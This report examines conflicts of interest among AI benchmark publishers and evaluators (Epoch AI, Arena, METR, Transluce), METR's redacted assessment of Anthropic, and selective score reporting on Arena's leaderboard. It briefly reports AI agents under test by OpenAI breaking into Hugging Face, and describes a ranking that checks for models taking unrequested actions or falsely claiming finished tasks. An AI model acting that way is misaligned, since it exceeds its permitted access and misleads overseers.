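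Google DeepMind has paid Epoch AI to evaluate its models, including its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026. xAI paid for evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024. Epoch AI also lists work with other publishers of headline numbers. It helped METR build a software-engineering benchmark and wrote a report with the AI Index on the cost of developing AI. Its government clients include the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the European Union's AI Office.

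In the list, Epoch AI gives amounts for most donations but not for commissioned work, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI supplies 2% or 20% of Epoch's income. Epoch says it charges at least as much as industry consultants. Its policy is to ask before each project whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

Epoch AI followed this policy in July 2025, when xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published everything, including a poor score of 2% on Tier 4. It had limited the length of the model's answers as xAI recommended. Network failures disrupted eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked such problems wrong, which could only have lowered the score. This is only one example, but a publisher that sold favorable scores would have handled the test differently.

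The newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids much of the difficulty by design. It consists of questions that no mathematician has solved, so there is no answer key to leak. Each question has a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution is right. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns this benchmark and sells access to the verifiers to anyone, although by July 2026 only OpenAI had bought it. A buyer still gains an advantage, because Epoch AI runs each model four times on a problem, while a company with its own copy of the verifier can try thousands of times and find out at once whether any attempt worked. A solution found that way is still new mathematics, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do in an ordinary test.

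### Arena, Artificial Analysis and Scale AI

Epoch AI supplements donations with commissioned work, while Arena relies on sales and investment. In September 2025 Arena launched a paid service called AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that annualised revenue more than tripled between December and June, to $100 million. Roof and Drew, in The Information, name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. All four have models that Arena's public leaderboard can rank.

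The arrangement resembles that of credit rating agencies, which charge the companies whose bonds they rate. Constantin adds that Arena's income is "consumption-based, not recurring". Customers pay for what they use rather than subscribing, so a developer unhappy with Arena can quickly cut its spending. The $100 million covers both developers and other businesses, so it is impossible to say how much Arena depends on the companies it ranks.

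Arena's founders answer such worries with what TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* calls "structural neutrality". Presumably they mean that the public votes blind and a developer can't buy those votes. But Arena sells analysis of the voters' preferences, and a developer that knows them can train its next model to please the voters. Developers also test unreleased models on the site, which raises a separate problem about which results reach the public. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

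In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors. Khosla was also an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large funding round for Anthropic in 2025, so both have money in companies that Arena ranks. As owners of Arena, however, they may also have a reason to keep the rankings fair, because the leaderboard would lose its value if people thought it was rigged.

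When Arena announced its funding, it also introduced a ranking of how well models are aligned, meaning how far they do what people intend. The ranking checks whether a model takes actions nobody requested, credits statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the funding, several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. OpenAI is a known Arena customer, but its models may simply behave better on those three counts, so the order doesn't prove favoritism or rule it out. Arena has disclosed that it sells to developers, and what it sells may well help them climb the leaderboard, but neither shows that payment has moved a model up or down.

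Artificial Analysis also sells both to businesses, which subscribe to its research on which model to use, and to AI companies, which pay it for private benchmarking. Its founders say that nobody pays for a place in the public rankings. It runs the tests for its Intelligence Index itself, so developers can't report only their best run, but it also chooses the tests and their weights while having developers as clients. Its early backers include Nat Friedman, an investor who also paid for the pilot of FrontierMath and who joined Meta in 2025. This is again a conflict of interest, though there is no sign so far that it has changed a score.

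Scale AI has the closest tie to a developer. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. Scale had published Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety five months earlier, so Meta's stake can't have influenced the original questions. Most of those questions are public, so access to them gives Meta no advantage. The exam also has a private set of questions for detecting models that have memorised the public ones. A part-owner could in principle gain an advantage from the private set, though nobody appears to have shown that Meta has done so.

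Scale had a conflict of interest before its deal with Meta. It mainly sold training data to AI developers, much of it written by experts, and an exam that every model fails is a good advertisement for expert data. Its customers took the new tie to Meta seriously. Within days of the deal, OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, without waiting for proof that Meta had seen OpenAI's confidential information.

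### Who else would pay

The publishers argue that hard benchmarks are expensive and few others will pay for them. Epoch AI turned to OpenAI after approaching several potential funders. Its largest expense on the Open Problems benchmark is paying mathematicians, which it partly covers by selling verifiers. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for questions. The errors in FrontierMath also support the publishers' argument. Even with OpenAI's money, more than 40% of the problems needed correction or removal, so a cheaper version would probably have been worse.

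Developers also have a good reason to pay for an honest test. A company that trains its models on the test can no longer tell whether they are improving, and may spend a lot of money on the wrong one. This reason is weaker for scores the company presents at a product launch than for tests it uses internally.

Philanthropies also fund benchmarks and their publishers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* credits the pilot of the Open Problems benchmark to a grant from Schmidt Sciences. In October 2026 Epoch AI received $22.7 million for general support from Coefficient Giving, its largest donor. Epoch AI would now find it much harder to argue that only a developer can pay for a mathematics test than it did in 2024, although a charity's heavy reliance on one donor is a different potential conflict of interest.

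Epoch AI took OpenAI's money because the problems were expensive to produce, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI had to own them or why its support had to stay secret until the day its own model set the record. xAI later paid for an evaluation with no confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI has bought access to verifiers that Epoch AI owns and will also sell to OpenAI's competitors. These later contracts show that a developer will sometimes pay for a hard test without owning it or controlling what the publisher can disclose, though OpenAI might have refused such terms in 2024, when Epoch AI had less bargaining power.

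## Independence: donors, staff and access at the non-profit evaluators

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Critics reply that a charity can depend on AI developers without charging them. METR's staff have friends and former colleagues at the companies, and its work requires access that the companies can refuse. Another non-profit evaluator gets more than a third of its money from developers' employees.

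An evaluator is fully independent of a developer if the developer's wishes don't affect what the evaluator examines, concludes or publishes. An evaluator can be independent in one of these respects but not the others. For example, it may be free to draw its own conclusions but see only the evidence the developer chose to show it.

Outsiders can rarely observe whether a developer's wishes affected an evaluation, so they have to judge by the ties they can see. METR applies such a test to its own staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that METR's conflict-of-interest policy tells staff to write down any potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less.

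### Donors with a stake in the developers

Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between all of them. The essay compares this to a hypothetical arrangement in which the companies are BP and Shell, the charity is "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator is "Cleaner Futures". Few people would accept charitable status as proof of independence in that case.

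A donor's shares in a company can affect an evaluator's finding only if the donor stands to lose from bad news about the company, and the evaluator knows this and fears for its next grant. That fear is hard to demonstrate. Many donors fund AI safety research because they think the technology is dangerous, and they may want an evaluator to be tough even on a company they partly own.

The best-documented case is Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools to oversee them. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees gave 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%, all from their personal holdings. The donors attached no restrictions, and the companies gave nothing.

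If these donations created a bias, it would probably favour Anthropic over OpenAI, since Anthropic's staff gave about five times as much. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mentions that Transluce has evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Readers of that evaluation would want to know that a rival's employees had recently supplied a third of Transluce's income. In its policy, Transluce promises to disclose, alongside its results, any money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either.

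The 38% may understate how much came from people with a financial stake in AI developers. Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave. The figure therefore excludes outside investors, as well as anyone who left Anthropic with a large block of shares and donated a year later. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers, whereas Epoch AI keeps part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks.

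METR and Epoch AI share a large donor, Coefficient Giving, which is Epoch AI's largest. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient also funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. SE Gyges (2026) reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient had funded the programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND knew all along that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

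METR and Epoch AI share a donor, Coefficient, which is a good reason to worry about what would happen to both if Coefficient lost interest in the subject, and perhaps about topics that neither would think of measuring. It is a much weaker reason to doubt any particular figure. Nobody has shown that Coefficient sees either organisation's results before publication, let alone changes them, so the two still count as separate publishers.

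### Friends, former colleagues and a shared office

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges quotes this admission and praises METR's candour, but thinks METR understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and by that standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

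People also move between AI companies and the evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Bak-Coleman cites Tom Cunningham, who went from OpenAI to METR and then worked on its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The evaluators also have people in common. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute before starting Guidelight, an AI standards group.

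A former employee's bias is hard to predict. Someone who has just left a developer may still own its shares or hope to return, but may also have left over a safety dispute. An evaluator who wants a job at the developer has a clearer reason to judge it leniently.

Marriages raise the same problem. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and METR investigated. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. The reply is relevant, but it doesn't establish when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat.

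By September these ties had become a political issue. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

The two complaints imply opposite errors. An evaluator who wants to please a developer would be likely to understate how dangerous its models are, while one who believes that AI threatens human survival, as many effective altruists do, would be likely to overstate it. But a figure showing that AI is improving very fast would suit both, because it supports fears of a catastrophe and also makes the company that built the model look good. METR's best-known numbers show this kind of fast improvement, so they need outside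 checking more than findings that only one side would welcome.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluate models. The alternatives Curi lists have ties of their own. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. A shortage of experts makes friendships hard to avoid, but an evaluator could still make new staff wait a year before they assess a former employer.

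### Access that a developer can withdraw

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments. These companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units by which developers bill for the use of their models. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

SE Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment, which seems right for some of them. Tokens that METR uses to test the donor's own model are part of the test, but free tokens for its everyday programming save it money, and it would lose those savings if a developer cut it off. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should neither hold its equity nor depend on it financially or operationally. Whether METR meets the second condition depends on how many tokens it gets from Anthropic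 and how easily it could replace them.

A developer can also refuse access altogether. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government and that banks cannot throw them out. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Without a legal role, an evaluator that hopes to return next year needs another invitation, which gives the developer influence over it even without a threat.

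METR's record with Anthropic gives some idea of whether METR loses access when it criticises a company. On 8 May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of a report in which Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

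METR also issued an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, but recommended that readers rely on the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material the reviewers had considered, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report. Publishing both reviews lets readers compare METR's opinion before and after Anthropic responded, which is more useful than a promise that the response made no difference.

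Three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access to its internal data, so in this case public criticism did not end the relationship. But this was a fairly mild test, because METR rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion, citing other evidence that the model could not do R&D by itself in key fields. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that called one of its models too dangerous to release.

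Developers often have rights over the text as well. On 1 September METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, based mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic had supplied. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Anthropic had even more power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because it could cut any part of the review or veto publication. The reviewers report that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still influence people who know about it when they write, but METR at least stated the terms at the top of each document, where readers can take them into account.

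### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to write down what independence requires. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than a hundred signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It contains five conditions:

- Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
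- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them make their disagreements known.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak freely to the company's board. The developer may cut text only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
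- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
- Their access should equal that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

The condition about other business would probably stop Artificial Analysis, whose chief executive signed the letter, from serving as an embedded evaluator for the developers that pay it for private benchmarking. But none of the five conditions deals specifically with donors who own shares in a developer.

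The Forum also publishes a standard called AEF-1, which METR and Transluce have both adopted in some form. Clause 2.2 requires that the developer under evaluation exercised no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman objects that the clause does not stop a rival developer from controlling the evaluator. The example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, clause 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it, but clause 2.2 would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

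Clause 2.3 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with this clause. At a minimum, Transluce takes people off an evaluation if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant. AEF-1 seems to have produced some real disclosure, since the 32% figure comes from Transluce's policy.

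Clause 2.4 requires clear disclosure of potential conflicts, and the most persuasive criticism concerns its checklist. Item 2.4(5) covers only people who work on the evaluation and for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, so it misses a person who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or is negotiating a job offer. Bak-Coleman points out that scientific journals routinely ask about past years, and that *PNAS*, a leading one, goes back 48 months. The checklist would also miss shares that an evaluator had given to a sister. AEF-1 does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

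The Forum could easily close the gap on past and future jobs and has no obvious reason not to. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but the examples don't establish that. They show that ties exist and that the checklist misses some of them, but none compares an evaluator's result with the result of someone who had the same evidence and no tie.

### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

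Such a comparison would be especially useful for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because METR could not publish most of its best evidence. METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI doing part of the research.

METR's staff worked on their estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's work over the eleven weeks. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*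 (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

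Anthropic had the right to redact, or black out, any non-public information. It used this right on a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and explained that the cuts removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Among the cuts was the analysis of what might slow progress down, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted with regret. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

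METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The Forum's letter would allow cuts that protect critical intellectual property, and Anthropic's stated reason fits that exception. But a right to cut anything non-public is much broader than the letter recommends.

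The cuts limit what readers can check, but they did not distort METR's conclusions, because METR had seen the uncut evidence. Anthropic's ability to decline requests could be more serious, since METR could not take account of evidence it never saw.

Readers can check some of the reasoning about benchmarks. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about 23 months of progress at the old pace. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

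METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The public can't easily choose between these explanations. It also can't see the unreleased models that, in Mowshowitz's reading, make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. Anthropic supplied the scores for those models, so this part of the evidence depends partly on the company.

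A cautious reader could accept from the published figures alone that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but not that the factor is close to two. That estimate and much of the case for the 80% figure depend on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, so both can reasonably be treated as the opinion of well-informed experts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers on both sides very uncertain, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

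Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, reports that one of the evaluators in this assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment, and it disclosed the talks anyway. But many reasonable outsiders would trust an assessment less on learning of such talks, so the tie matters by METR's own test, and METR could have kept that person off the team.

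The headline number is weak evidence on whether METR went easy on its host, Anthropic, because METR might have published the same number if it had wanted to please the company. Anthropic had two uses for a high estimate. It was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, and investors might well read a doubled pace as good news. Amodei had also been citing the speed of progress as a reason for the industry to slow down. Anthropic later wrote that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

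A companion review published the same day is better evidence of independence. Anthropic had said in a public report in August that AI had less than doubled the speed of research. But according to Brinsa, the copy that METR read gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, while also finding it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

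Anthropic had little reason to want that published, and only someone with access to the private report could have found it. If evaluators had no ties to developers, findings like this one would not come out unless a government obtained the documents by law.

Some people at METR are uneasy about relying on private evidence. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argued six weeks before the assessment appeared that "We can't develop safety standards if we have to rely on opaque judgment". Her reason, given in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), is that the science is too young for auditing. An accountant can check a company's books in private because the profession has agreed on how to keep them. But there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so other researchers need to see the evidence to argue about what it means.

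On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic to request the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, and added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the committee would keep the material confidential, so Anthropic's reason for not publishing it did not justify withholding it from the committee. He asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, people it did not choose will for the first time be able to compare METR's conclusions with the evidence, though the committee would need its own technical advisers to do this well.

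## Selective reporting: who decides which scores are seen

Anthropic cut much of the evidence from METR's assessment, but METR could tell readers that something was missing. When a developer withholds a benchmark score, readers usually don't learn that the score exists. Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. It can make a sound test misleading even if every published score is correct. If two equally good models take twenty tests and each wins ten, each developer can truthfully report its model's ten wins and omit the ten losses.

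### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-documented case concerns Arena's ranking by visitors' votes. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rate players in sports and online games. It gives every model a positive strength π and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j is

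P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should win three votes out of four against a model with strength 1. Arena's software looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Not every pair of models has to meet, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula predicts how often A would beat C.

*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes a final, cosmetic step in which Arena puts the models' strengths on a logarithmic scale, multiplies by 400 and adds 1,000, so that the ratings look like chess ratings. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes.

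### The best of many tries

Any rating from a limited number of votes is partly luck. The standard error measures how large that luck typically is. Suppose it is 10 points, and a developer submits ten variants of a model that are all exactly as good as each other, with a true rating of 1,200. Some will score above 1,200 and some below. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 1,215 on average. In general,

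average excess = standard error × e(N)

where e(N) is the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 equally good variants therefore scores about 20 points too high. Most of the gain comes from the first few tries.

In practice the variants usually differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10, the best-scoring of ten will be about 34 points above the family's average. Roughly 27 of those points are real and 7 are luck, which goes away when new people vote. Picking the better variant is ordinary product development, and a leaderboard can fairly reward it if the developer releases the variant it tested.

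In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of a small model to Arena without saying so. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had 95% intervals of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error near 10. With that error, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more almost a quarter of the time.

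LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

### Meta's 27 variants

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants on Arena and could choose which one to publish. They identified the developers by asking each unnamed model who had made it, so the counts are approximate. They attributed 27 variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, or 43 including those on Arena's image leaderboard. They attributed ten to Google and none to academic laboratories.

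The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one public, which ranked second. This variant was not the model that people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. Arena then added the downloadable version to the site. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Luck was probably the smaller problem here, since the customised version may well have been better at winning votes. The larger problem was that the public could learn little from its rating about the model Meta released.

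The two sides disagree about how much private testing adds to a score. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper reports the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. More variants can't produce a smaller gain, so at least one figure is wrong. LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

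*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, also argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. This seems right, because a gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck alone would produce.

The formula above also gives Arena's 11 points if the standard error is about 5. The standard error is larger with fewer votes, so with 1,000 votes instead of 3,000, the same 50 variants would give about 19 points. Arena's current policy lets it list a model after 1,000 votes, though it says it typically collects more.

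Arena adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If a rating combines 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 new ones, half the bias remains, and after 27,000 new votes only a tenth does. This helps people who consult the leaderboard months later, but it helps less with launch-day headlines, because journalists report a new model's rank when it has the fewest new votes.

LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. It also said that in early 2025 it had helped Cohere, which employs several of the paper's authors, test nine models, by its count two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in future that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear on this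 point and that some small laboratories may not have known they had the option.

Cohere's models compete on Arena, so the critics also had a conflict of interest. They disclose it and say they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few battles.

### Unequal data and missing models

When Arena shows a model more often, the model's rating becomes more precise and its developer can also collect more data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every request visitors send to it, and can use these to learn what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues found that on their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

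LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its official statistics and that the critics had counted only 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the paper counts 41 fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight models. The two categories add up to 38.6%, so both sides agree that closed models got around 60%. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often have several of them.

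To find out whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors, and had another AI model judge the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
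| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the general exam MMLU fell slightly. Part of the explanation may be that visitors repeat requests. About 7% of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024 were sent again word for word in January.

LMArena objected that the result doesn't apply to Arena because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that the two rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 98.6%. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of request. The experiment shows that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena's questions without making it generally better, but not how many points it would add to the model's Arena rating.

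Removing models can also distort the ratings. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that Arena had, without notice, almost stopped showing. This affected 80% of closed models and a modestly higher share of open ones, 88 to 89%. The Bradley-Terry model assumes conditions stay the same, but the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but was removed early would keep a rating based mostly on English requests.

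### What Arena has changed

The critics made five recommendations. As of late October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | No. Arena gives the results privately to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, only Arena's capacity |
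| Retire closed and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models in the way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Yes |

Arena also made changes of its own. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has tagged any model that went through anonymous testing as "preliminary", even if there was only one variant. But the policy no longer includes the number of fresh votes needed to remove the tag.

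In July 2025 LMArena began giving less weight to battles between models that are often paired. This corrects the ratings for unequal exposure, though developers whose models appear more often still get more data. LMArena later stopped showing each model's best plausible rank, which favored new models with few votes, and now shows the rank by score with the range of plausible ranks.

By April 2026, Arena required developers who wanted a score at launch for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that they would release the same model (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). This rule directly addresses what Meta did. But Arena has become less open about its data. In 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, while in its 2026 policies it promises to share only "a fraction" of its data.

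Arena could remove the luck without limiting private tests if it calculated a released model's rating only from votes cast after the release. Developers would still get feedback on unreleased models, which is the benefit Arena defends, and the critics also accept that there are good reasons for private testing. But a new model would have no rating for days or weeks. Arena has already discarded early votes at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month. The changelog doesn't give the reason.

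### Luck without secret tests

The top score on a leaderboard can overstate a model's ability even if nobody hides any results. When many models of similar ability take the same test, the one that scores highest has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full set. It then scales the result to the full number of tasks.

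On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, 173 models had results and two tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated this top score by 0.9 points, and their method places 13 models in the top group. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may still be real improvements, because the previous record-holder had probably been lucky too and the two errors partly cancel. But readers can learn very little from a press release about a half-point record.

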